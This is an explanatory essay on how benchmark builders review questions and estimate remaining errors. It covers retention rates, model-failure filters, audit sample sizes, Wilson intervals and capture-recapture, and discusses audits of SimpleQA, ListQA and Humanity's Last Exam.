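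### When one pass is enough

One pass is defensible when a reviewer can verify the answer quickly from a clear source. For example, anyone can open the linked page and confirm in a minute that Motavita was founded in 1816. If 5% of such questions are flawed, and the reviewer catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, about 0.6% of the accepted questions will still be flawed. A second pass over 1,000 questions would remove four or five more flawed questions and discard about 45 sound ones. The money would be better spent on finding repeated questions.

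A single quick pass is much harder to justify when a question requires expertise and a long chain of reasoning. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes two rounds of review. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, which the organisers expected to take three to five minutes each. Reviewers did not have to verify the worked solution if this would take more than five minutes. In the second round, reviewers saw the feedback from the first and decided which questions to approve.

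This is nominally more than a single pass, but the time limit exempts the questions with the longest solutions from a full check, and those are where errors are easiest to make and hardest to see. In five minutes, a reviewer can judge whether a question is precise and belongs to its field, but usually can't verify two pages of algebra. The second round was also not independent, because its reviewers could take a favourable first review as a sign that somebody had checked the solution.

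The questions had also gone through a model-failure filter before they reached the reviewers. In the example with the checking model, such a filter would keep only the 270 mismatches, raising the share of flawed questions from 10% to 33% before human review. If reviewers caught 60% of flawed questions and wrongly rejected 5% of sound ones, 17% of the questions that passed a single review would still be flawed. If the time limit cut the catch rate to 30%, that share would be 27%. These numbers are only illustrative, but later audits of Humanity's Last Exam did find many wrong answers.

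Checking such questions properly takes a lot of time. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 449 reasoning problems, 17 experts with graduate degrees spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality checks, about two hours for each problem kept. At that rate, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would have needed more than 5,000 hours, while three five-minute reviews of each would take 625 hours.

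Even a careful expert can be wrong about a hard question, so one person's objection is weak evidence. On a health-related part of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues found that experts disputed 18% of the answers when several reviewers were used and 25% when only one was. If the larger group was right, more than a quarter of the single reviewers' objections were mistaken. A team that discards every question that one expert disputes will lose some sound ones, probably including those that only a few specialists can answer.

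## What does the share of annotations kept after review show?

As evidence of quality, benchmark builders often publish how many questions reviewers accepted, corrected and discarded. The retention rate is the share of submitted questions that remain after review. ListQA's writers submitted 10,032 questions and the team released 9,045, a retention rate of 90%.

That 90% includes 3,957 questions (39%) that reviewers passed unchanged and 5,088 (51%) that they corrected. They discarded the remaining 987 (10%). More than half of the released questions therefore differ from what their writers submitted. The 39% is the better measure of the writers' drafts, because the 90% also counts questions the team rescued by editing.

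The rate also depends on what a team counts as a submission. If writers submit 100 questions, reviewers send back 40, and 30 of those pass after all 40 are rewritten and resubmitted, the team has kept 90% of its questions but only 64% of its 140 submissions. A team that starts counting after software has removed malformed questions will report a higher rate than one that counts everything. Some cuts have little to do with errors, including most of those that turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified.

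### What ListQA's reviewers and auditors found

The 6,075 questions that reviewers corrected or discarded drew 8,750 flags, since one question could have several errors.

| Error type | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| Typo or grammar | 3,565 | 40.7% |
| Vague wording | 2,502 | 28.6% |
| Problems with sub-lists | 1,020 | 11.7% |
| Inaccurate data | 768 | 8.8% |
| Missing items | 532 | 6.1% |
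| Wrong year range | 219 | 2.5% |
| Wrong order | 144 | 1.6% |

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran count only inaccurate data, about a tenth of the flags, as factual errors and call the rest surface-level. This is too generous, because a missing item, a wrong year range or a wrong order can also make a system lose credit for a correct answer. Together with inaccurate data, these types account for 1,663 flags, or 19%. Allowing for overlaps, between 8% and 17% of all submissions had at least one such error. Vague wording is also more than a surface-level problem if it leaves a question with two answers.

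The team audited 481 released questions, drawn at random from all eight topics and both question types, to measure what the reviewers had missed. They compared each reference answer with its source table and found errors in eight questions, or 1.7%. Most of these questions had ambiguous wording, which the team had classed as a surface-level error.

The audit is much better evidence of quality than the 90% figure, because it checks the released questions directly. At an error rate of 1.7%, about 150 of them have errors, though with a sample of this size the true number could be half or twice that. The auditors relied on the same Wikipedia tables as the writers and reviewers, so an incomplete table could have misled all three groups.

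The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Reviewers flagged vague wording in 25% of submissions, yet auditors found errors of any kind in fewer than 2% of released questions. If every flag was right, the reviewers caught at least about 94% of the vague questions and fixed nearly all of those they kept. That is possible, but the auditors may also have accepted wording that the reviewers would have flagged. The team could test this by giving the original reviewers a mix of audited and new questions.

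### Can review outcomes replace agreement?

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call their review outcomes "functionally equivalent" to inter-annotator agreement as a sign of quality. But most of these outcomes come from one reviewer's verdict on one writer's question, so they cannot show whether a second reviewer would agree.

Suppose two reviewers each flag 61% of the questions, as ListQA's reviewers did overall. If both always flag the same questions, they agree on 100%. If both flag at random, they agree on 0.61² + 0.39², or about 52%. In both cases each reviewer would pass 39% of the questions unchanged, so the share kept doesn't show whether reviewers were careful or flagged at random.

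Kappa would have suited ListQA unusually well, because the verdicts were split fairly evenly between "no issues" and "flagged". A second, independent verdict on a few hundred submissions would have shown whether different reviewers flag the same questions.

Agreement cannot replace review either, because annotators can make the same mistake. *MAPLE* (2026), a dataset of medical trial summaries, reports an average kappa of 0.80 for the sentences that annotators selected, but people still reviewed the annotations independently.

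ListQA's extra checks also went mostly to questions that had already been flagged. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran write that at least three people assessed every question. The steps they describe include three people for a corrected question (the writer, the reviewer and the person who verified the correction) but only two for a question that passed review unchanged. If the reviewer missed an error in an unchanged question, nobody was due to look at it again unless it was included in the audit.

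### Why one retention rate fits very different benchmarks

Retention depends on three quantities: the share of submissions that are flawed (r), the catch rate (c) and the false-alarm rate (a). If reviewers discard everything they flag, they lose r × c of the submissions because of real flaws and (1 − r) × a by mistake, so

retention = 1 − r × c − (1 − r) × a

If reviewers repair questions instead, the same formula gives the share that pass untouched. One equation cannot determine three unknowns. A retention rate of 84% is possible when no submission is flawed and reviewers wrongly reject 16% of them. It is also possible when every submission is flawed and reviewers notice only 16%. Less extreme combinations can be just as misleading:

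| | Weak writers | Strict reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed before review (r) | 20% | 5% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate (a) | 5% | 13.7% |
| Retention | 84% | 84% |
| Flawed after review | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Share of discarded questions that were flawed | 75% | 19% |

Both teams would report that they kept 84% of their questions, but one benchmark has four times as many flawed questions as the other.

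Rechecking the discarded questions is the quickest way to tell weak writers from strict reviewers. In a sample of 50 discards, an expert would expect to find about 38 real flaws if the writers were weak and about nine if the reviewers were strict. In a sample of 50 released questions, the expert would expect about five and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rechecking discards also recovers sound questions, which is valuable when each took an expert hours to write. ListQA's audit covered only released questions, so it gives no estimate of how many of the 987 discards were sound.

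A team can also add items of known quality to the review queue. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo does this for its English test, which uses AI-generated questions reviewed by people. Duolingo also keeps separate counts of items that pass without edits, pass after edits, and fail, and records which part of an item the reviewer changed. Reviewers who pass everything may have to repeat their training.

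Once a team knows the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, it can solve the retention formula for the share of flawed submissions:

r = (1 − retention − a) / (c − a)

With 84% retention, a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated share of annotations that were flawed before review is 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%. With a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, it is 5%. The estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the team measured the false-alarm rate as 15% instead of 13.7%, the estimate would fall to about 2%, so the team needs to plant many sound items as well as flawed ones.

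Breaking retention down by reviewer takes little work, because the team already has the data. If reviewers receive questions at random, they should see about the same share of flawed ones. When one keeps 97% and another 71%, they are probably applying different standards, and an average of 84% would hide the difference. High rates of rejection or heavy editing are harder to interpret. Von Davier and colleagues treat them as a possible sign of a systematic weakness in the automatic question writing, but overly strict reviewers would produce the same numbers.

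### What published rates mean

Some published rates come from comparing two people's answers. For *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected multiple-choice questions without answer keys from Pakistani school exams. Two annotators answered all but five of the 17,565 questions, and the team kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither flagged it or was unsure. This left 14,459 questions (82.3%). Of the 3,106 excluded questions, 1,611 (52%) had conflicting answers, 1,247 were flagged, 243 had an annotator who was unsure, and five had only one annotation.

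Excluding flagged, unsure and single annotations, the two annotators gave the same answer to 90.0% of questions. Corrected for chance, with chance agreement fixed at 25% for four options, agreement is 0.87. The retention rate is lower than the agreement rate because it also counts the questions that annotators set aside.

Even this rate does not determine how many answers are wrong. If each annotator is right on about 95% of questions, makes mistakes independently and picks wrong options at random, the two will agree on 90% of questions, and only about 0.1% of the agreed answers will be wrong. If instead four in five questions are easy and always answered correctly, while the rest have one tempting wrong option that each annotator picks half the time, they will still agree on 90%, but about 5.6% of the agreed answers will be wrong. Real annotation probably falls between these two cases.

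The team later removed another 1,700 questions, mostly duplicates, which left 12,759, or 73% of those that entered annotation. The duplicates were no worse than the questions they repeated, so the 82% kept before this removal is a better measure of annotation quality. The 73% is more useful for estimating how many questions a similar project would need. Both figures exclude the other half of the benchmark, 13,630 questions from websites that already supplied answers.

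The share of annotations kept can be much lower when each item has to meet more requirements. *AISE-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from real queries typed into an academic search engine. For each query, annotators had to classify the question, plan and run a series of database requests, check the settings of each request, and write an answer with working links. The team annotated more than 6,000 candidates and completed more than 4,000 reviews, but only 1,133 items passed, less than 19% of the candidates.

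Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the number of parts that must all be right, and arithmetic supports this explanation. Annotators who get each part right 80% of the time, independently, could have a retention rate of 80% for questions with one part but only 33% for questions with five.

Reviewers may also have lowered the rate by disagreeing about what was correct. Zhang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.66 on 356 complex samples without naming the measure. If 0.66 is the fraction of samples on which reviewers agreed, they disagreed on about a third, and whether a candidate passed depended partly on who reviewed it. The share of reviewed candidates that passed is unknown, because reviewers could send an item back for a second round, and 250 of the final items had two reviews. Zhang and colleagues drew the 150 questions in their main test from those 250, so its scores come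 from the most thoroughly reviewed part of the set.

At the other extreme, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how uncertain AI systems are, reports that reviewers rejected one of 592 questions in one of its three question types. GPT-5 rewrote existing questions in three ways, and graduate students accepted, edited or rejected each rewrite.

| Type of question | Accepted | Edited | Rejected |
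|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly one correct answer | 497 (84%) | 67 (11%) | 28 (4.7%) |
| Accepts any one of several answers | 543 (92%) | 48 (8%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Deliberately lacks a key detail | 348 (59%) | 218 (37%) | 26 (4.4%) |

The figure in the second row is near-perfect for two reasons. The rewriting was easy. For example, a request for the two main factions in the English Civil War became a request for one of them. The guideline for this type also listed only two outcomes, "accepted" and "accepted with edits", so annotators had no official way to reject a question.

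The first and last rows have almost the same rejection rate, but reviewers edited more than three times as many of the questions that were meant to lack a detail. GPT-5 often removed so much context that only "Who said that?" remained, and annotators had to restore some of it. The share kept, about 95% for both types, doesn't show how badly the model did at this task. The final set has 539 complete groups of three, 91% of the original 592, because a rejection at any stage removed the whole group.

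### When a model's failures decide what stays

Many recent benchmarks also use a model-failure filter, which keeps only the questions that chosen AI models get wrong. It keeps questions with wrong answer keys too, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates (5%) have wrong keys, and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it answers 80% of the other 950 questions correctly, it misses 190. The filter keeps these 190 and all 50 questions with wrong keys, so about 21% of the filtered set has a wrong key.

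| Sound questions the model answers correctly | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Retention | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 53% | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 24% | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 10% | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 6% | 84% |

The writers and their error rate are the same in every row, so retention falls only because the model gets better. After such a filter, retention mainly measures how good the model is. A filter built on a strong current model will also keep more wrong answer keys than the same filter built on a weak one.

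The number of models that must fail before a question is kept also affects the share of wrong keys. Suppose a team uses four models that each answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and make independent mistakes. If one failure is enough to keep a question, as it was for SimpleQA's writers, 59% of the sound questions remain and about 8% of the filtered set has a wrong key. If all four must fail, only one or two sound questions remain alongside 50 with wrong keys. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but requiring more failures would still raise the share of wrong keys.

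*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) gives direct evidence that strong models' failures concentrate on wrong labels. It examined SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. A 70-billion-parameter model gave the official label a probability below 0.7% for 45 sentences, and 75% of these were mislabelled. At a looser cut-off of about 5%, 67% of 136 sentences were mislabelled. The model failed as a guide for choosing which examples to test because it kept picking such sentences, while a model a tenth of its size worked well on the same data.

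Humanity's Last Exam, which also went through such a filter, had similar problems. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 of its 2,500 items as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Not every revision involved a wrong key. But on the items whose problem or answer was wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the corrections, so many of the answers previously marked wrong had been correct. The filter only partly explains these errors, because the human reviews were also rushed.

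### The case for difficulty filters and how to make them safer

Builders use these filters because easy questions no longer separate good systems. If two systems answer the same 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and one answers 40 of the remaining 100 correctly while the other answers 60, they score 94% and 96% on the full set. On the remaining 100, they score 40% and 60%. The 900 easy questions cost money to run and grade without helping to compare the systems. A smaller set also leaves more time to check each question.

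In *KMMMU*, a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) tested about 68,000 questions on four models in turn, removing the questions each model answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, or 5%. They treat the filter as a signal of difficulty only. As evidence that the questions are valid, they rely on the sources, which are official exams and competitions, and on five native speakers who compared the extracted text, images and answer keys with the originals.

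This is the right division of labour, but the filter makes small error rates matter. If 0.5% of the 68,000 questions had a wrong key and none of the four models matched those keys, all 340 questions would survive and make up nearly 10% of the benchmark. If each model had a one-in-four chance of matching a wrong key, such questions would make up about 3%. Lee and colleagues also compared the wording of the questions before and after filtering and found little change in the overall mix. That comparison can reveal a shift in topics but not a build-up of wrong keys.

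The filter is also unfair to the models used in it. Suppose two models each fail 200 of 1,000 sound questions, with 100 failures in common. If the builders keep only the questions that one model fails, that model scores 0% and the other, equally accurate on the full set, scores 50%. Lee and colleagues warn that their hardest subset, 627 questions that three further models all missed, is a stress test relative to those models, not a neutral measure of difficulty.

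The most natural safeguard is to recheck every question that no model solves, as MADQA's builders did after completing their benchmark. The filter leaves fewer questions to check, but an ordinary check may not be enough. In the example where the model answers 95% of the sound questions, suppose an expert catches 90% of the wrong keys and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound questions. About 50 questions would remain, and five of them, or 10%, would have wrong keys. If the same expert had checked the unfiltered 1,000 questions, about 0.6% of those remaining would have wrong keys.

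Software can help find broken questions, but some methods can also remove valid hard ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that many of the hardest questions in its training data were broken. To check them, it had a model judge each reference answer, had a model derive the answer again with tools, or accepted a question only if several independent solvers agreed. Requiring agreement suits training data, where losing hard questions may be acceptable. In a benchmark, it would remove the questions that no model can solve, which the filter was meant to find. Builders can partly avoid this by filtering with a model that answers once without tools and checking with stronger models that have tools and many attempts.

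Later models can help check the answer keys without further annotation. The best system that Lee and colleagues tested answered 52% of their 627 hardest questions correctly, so at most about half of those keys can be wrong. This limit is loose, but it drops each time a better model solves more of the set. Questions that remain unsolved year after year are either very hard or broken, and they are the ones most worth an expert's review.

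Builders can also make easy questions harder instead of throwing them away. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, wrote 2,366 questions about images to test knowledge of Polish culture and language. They gave 11 models the image and the answer options but not the question. If the models still succeeded more than about 60% of the time, people reviewed the question and replaced weak options, added new ones or removed the options altogether. No question stayed in the set because a model had failed it, so this step did not raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. But a question with a wrong key would rarely look too easy, so it would usually miss this extra review.

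The method takes more work and does not remove every shortcut. In the final test, six leading model configurations got 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice items right when they saw the image and options but not the question.

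## How many errors remain after release, and how are they estimated?

Review before release never removes every flaw, and the number of flawed questions that reviewers missed can't be inferred from the number they discarded. To estimate what remains, auditors draw a random sample of the released items, recheck each one against evidence, and report the share with errors. They also report an interval, because another random sample would give a slightly different share.

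Auditors need a written definition of an error before they start, since one person may accept a question with a vague unit and another may reject it. They also need a random sample. Builders can use user reports to fix items but not to calculate an error rate, because users mostly notice mistakes in questions that a strong model got "wrong", and flawed questions are unusually common among those.

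### SimpleQA's audit

Every question in SimpleQA had already passed blind re-answering, so two annotators agreed on each reference answer. Wei and colleagues then drew 1,000 of the 4,326 questions at random and had a third annotator answer them. ChatGPT compared these answers with the reference answers and marked 56 as wrong, and the researchers read all 56.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT accepted the third annotator's answer | 944 |
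| ChatGPT wrongly rejected the answer | 15 |
| The third annotator gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third annotator contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or reference answer had a real flaw | 28 |

The 28 real flaws give an error rate of 2.8%. Counting every mismatch as a flaw would have doubled it to 5.6%. Ambiguity was among the most common flaws. For example, some questions asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

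The estimate misses any flaw that the third annotator's answer did not expose. For example, John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was on show in both 2014 and 2015, so an annotator who found the same year as the question writer would have matched the reference answer. If the third annotator's answers exposed only 70% of the flaws, the true rate would be 4%. Wei and colleagues also note that their figure assumes ChatGPT never accepted a wrong answer.

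### An interval for a small error rate

The usual margin of error works well for scores near 50% but badly for error rates near zero. If auditors find no errors at all, the margin is also zero, as if they had proved the benchmark perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true error rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result:

interval = (p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

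Here p is the share of sampled items with errors, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For SimpleQA, p is 0.028 and n is 1,000:

- p + z² / 2n = 0.028 + 0.0019 = 0.0299
- z × √(p × (1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) = 1.96 × 0.0053 = 0.0104
- 1 + z² / n = 1.0038

The interval therefore runs from (0.0299 − 0.0104) / 1.0038 to (0.0299 + 0.0104) / 1.0038, or from about 1.9% to 4.0%. This means between 84 and 174 flawed questions in the whole benchmark. The formula treats the sample as a tiny part of the set, but SimpleQA's sample was almost a quarter of it, so the true interval is a little narrower.

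The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the auditors overlook a kind of flaw, they will overlook it in a larger sample too.

A small sample may contain no errors even when the benchmark has many. Suppose auditors check 50 items and find none wrong. If 6% of the benchmark were flawed, the chance of drawing 50 sound items would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. An error rate of about 6% is therefore only just implausible, and a benchmark of 4,000 questions could contain about 240 flawed ones. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit of 7.1%.

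### Audit samples are usually too small

Klie and colleagues found that only 18% of the dataset papers that involved human annotation reported an error rate. They collected 80 reported rates, of which 64 came from a sample. The median sample had 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many teams picked a round number such as 100 or 200, or a fixed percentage of the dataset.

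The precision of an error estimate depends mainly on the number of items checked, so checking a fixed percentage of a benchmark is a poor rule. A 5% sample is 50 items if the benchmark has 1,000 questions and 1,000 items if it has 20,000. The table gives the Wilson interval for samples in which auditors find errors in 4% of the items.

| Items checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
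| 50 | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 200 | 8 | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 500 | 20 | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.0% to 5.4% |

If 200 items are checked, the highest plausible error rate is almost four times the lowest. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and add that even this may be too few if the items are related. A random 1,000 questions from SimpleQA would include about 27 on the founding of Colombian towns, and one unreliable list of dates could make many of their answers wrong.

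Klie and colleagues cite TACRED, a dataset for classifying how two things named in a sentence are related, as a case where the sample checked for errors was too small. Its builders checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. A later team put the rate near 50%, based on a smaller and biased sample. A third team inspected the whole dataset and found errors in 23.9% of it.

The size of the first sample does not explain this gap, because the Wilson interval for 20 errors in 300 items runs from 4.4% to 10.1%, far below 23.9%. The builders must have missed errors that the third team noticed, or used a more lenient definition of an error. Checking 3,000 items in the same way would probably have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

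Auditors can also make better use of a limited budget by checking suspicious questions at a higher rate, provided they weight the results to correct for it. Suppose no model solves 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. The auditors check all 100 and find 30 flawed, then check a random 100 of the other 900 and find 2 flawed. The 2% rate in the second group implies about 18 flaws among the 900, which brings the estimate for the whole benchmark to 48 flaws, or 4.8%. Dividing the 32 flaws found by the 200 questions checked would give 16%, more than three times the weighted estimate.

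### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

An audit needs someone whose judgment is more reliable than the original review. When no such person is available, two independent reviewers can estimate how many flaws they both missed using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks.

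Suppose two reviewers check the same questions separately. The first finds 30 flaws, the second finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 30 flaws, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the 25 flaws on the second list are half of all the flaws, there are about 50 in total:

total flaws ≈ 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Together the reviewers found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different flaws, so about ten of an estimated 50 remain. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. It would be about 63 with 12 flaws in common and about 42 with 18.

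The method assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy flaws, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer finds 120 flaws, and 81 easy and 9 hard ones appear on both lists. The estimated total is 120 × 120 / 90, or 160, but the actual total is 200. The reviewers have found 150 different flaws between them, so they would conclude that 10 remain when there are 50.

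False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five flags on each list were mistakes, and none of these appeared on both lists, the reviewers really found 25 and 20 flaws. The corrected estimate is 25 × 20 / 15, or about 33, instead of 50. Someone therefore has to check the flags that appear on only one list before calculating the estimate. Even then, the result should be treated as a minimum, because most reviewers miss some of the same flaws.

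### Why estimates for SimpleQA differ

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were flawed. A year later, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (11.9%) while building SimpleQA Verified. They compared the original links with answers from several AI models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions with non-numeric answers because the questions were clearly ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers. They removed another 44 with numeric answers because the sources' values differed from the reference answer by more than 5%.

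The two percentages describe different sets of questions. By this stage, Haas and colleagues had already cut the set several times, and their preference for questions that leading models missed had made flawed questions more likely to be kept.

Selection can't explain the whole difference, though. An error rate of 2.8% implies about 121 flawed questions in the original set, which is fewer than the 145 that Haas and colleagues removed, even if all of them had survived every earlier cut. The upper end of the interval implies 174, but five in six of those would have had to survive cuts that discarded 72% of the set. Haas and colleagues must also have applied a stricter standard or searched more thoroughly. A third annotator who answers once may stop at the first page, while several search-assisted models are more likely to find a second answer.

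Some of the removed questions were probably disputable rather than simply wrong. Removing the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5. If the model had failed all of them, its score would have risen to about 61, so it must have matched the reference answer on roughly a third, as would be expected for questions with two defensible answers.

The 145 removals also don't include errors that Haas and colleagues corrected. They fixed some answers and links during the same step, and later found questions that asked for a month and year but had a full date as the reference answer. One source link led to a page about a digital collectible. Counting removed questions can therefore overstate some problems and miss others.

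An audit that reuses the question writer's source, as ListQA's did, cannot reveal facts that the source omits. In a better audit, the auditor would search for the answer using only the question, then compare the result with the source.

### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and published the result as HLE-Verified in February 2026. In the first stage, they looked for questions that were usable as released. Outside experts judged the problem, the reference answer and the worked solution separately. Several strong AI models also attempted each question eight times each, and software compared their answers with the reference. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions. To accept a question, they needed positive reasons to consider the problem and the answer correct, not just a failure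 to find errors.

In the second stage, two independent expert teams each proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable. They corrected the problem, then the solution, then the answer, and noted every change. AI models generated further versions. In-house experts then chose or combined the proposals, keeping edits as small as possible and rejecting any repair that would change what the question tested. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remain in the release, each labeled with the source of doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

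Zhai and colleagues sorted the flaws into 19 types:

| Part of the item | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 5 | Missing information, a false premise, notation that changes the meaning |
| Worked solution | 10 | Circular reasoning, a missing assumption, a rule used where it does not apply |
| Answer | 4 | Wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, badly formatted |

Wrong answers were by far the most common answer flaw in every subject, and made up 97% of answer flaws in biology and medicine. In one medical question, the reference answer attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve to damage in the reticular formation. The correct location is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. In computer science, 95% of the flaws in problem statements came from notation or formatting.

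Some corrections are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what fraction of drafts should be accepted when both models are the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because different computing routines give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But an engineer running this check on real hardware might well see a figure just below 1, so the question may have been ambiguous rather than wrong.

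### What the corrections did to scores

Zhai and colleagues report that scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average. In their main comparison, on questions without images, the seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
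| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

"Repaired questions" here means those whose problem or answer changed. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 points on the repaired questions and 7.8 points overall, so they must make up about 26% of the total. Most of the other rows give nearly the same share. This is much smaller than the 1,143 repairs would suggest, because many repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score.

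The number of flawed items in Humanity's Last Exam depends on what counts as a flaw. Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. About a quarter had a faulty problem or reference answer that the team could repair. Another 28% were unresolved, and some of these are probably sound. The share with a flaw that affects scores is therefore roughly between a quarter and a half.

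Correcting the questions changed the gaps between models but not their order. DeepSeek trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.1 points on the original set and by 2.4 on the corrected set, so the flawed questions did not affect both scores equally.

Every model also did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected set as a whole. DeepSeek scored 47.5 on the repaired questions and 36.4 overall. One likely reason is that the exam's model-failure filter let easy questions through if their reference answers were wrong, and models could score on these questions once the answers were corrected.

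The repair process may be another reason. Models saw earlier model responses and proposed corrected answers, and experts chose among the proposals. An unsure expert may choose a wrong answer because several models agree on it, and tested models that make the same mistake will then score a point. The experts had the final decision, which limits this risk. There is also no sign that Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, benefited unusually, since its gain was among the smaller ones.

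Zhai and colleagues left out doubtful questions, arguing that including a flawed question biases the scores while excluding a sound one mainly reduces coverage. But exclusion can also introduce bias. They repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and most of the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first stage stayed unresolved. Mathematics and the sciences therefore count for more in a score on the 1,811 certified questions than they did in the original score.

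### Other audits and the builders' replies

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific papers, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. It used its own search system and independent experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

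Under the standard that SimpleQA's writers had to meet, answers that depend on interpretation would also count as flawed, raising the share to about half. But a contradicting paper does not prove an error, since the paper may be wrong or describe different conditions. FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

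The exam's builders responded with their own audit of health-related questions, which found error rates of 18% with several reviewers and 25% with one. They consider the single-reviewer setting close to FutureHouse's, so much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how many people had to agree before an answer counted as wrong. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, because both audits covered subjects chosen in advance.

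The builders have also changed the question set several times. Scale AI, the data company that built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, rewarded people for reporting flawed questions until March 2025. In April, it removed reported errors and questions that a web search could answer, fixed the set at 2,500 questions, and kept the older version as HLE-preview. After about a year of further corrections, Scale Labs introduced HLE-Rolling, a version that the builders continue to update. They also replaced questions that had become too easy.

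The latest version is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, adopted it in October 2026 in place of the original exam. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64%. The announcement gives no error rate, but, as with KMMMU, the best score implies that probably no more than about a third of the reference answers are wrong.

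The limit is tighter for reasoning questions, where both leading models scored 78%, than for knowledge questions, where they scored 58% and 50%. Knowledge questions may be harder for models that can't search the web, but wrong reference answers could also contribute. Auditing a random sample from each half would show how much wrong answers contribute.

### Repairing, removing or marking doubtful items

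After finding a flawed question, builders can repair it, remove it or keep it with a warning. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are doubtful. A system answers 630 of the 900 sound questions correctly and is marked correct on 10 of the doubtful ones. If the doubtful questions were repaired, it would answer 60 of them correctly.

| Choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave the benchmark unchanged | 640 of 1,000, or 64% |
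| Remove the doubtful questions | 630 of 900, or 70% |
| Repair them all | 690 of 1,000, or 69% |
| Mark them and report both scores | 64% on all questions, 70% on the sound ones |

Removing a flawed question takes the least work. If the team has saved the result for each question, it can recalculate every old score without running any system again. Removal makes sense when a replacement is easy to write or many similar questions remain. It does more harm when the flawed questions are concentrated in one subject, since that subject may almost disappear from the benchmark.

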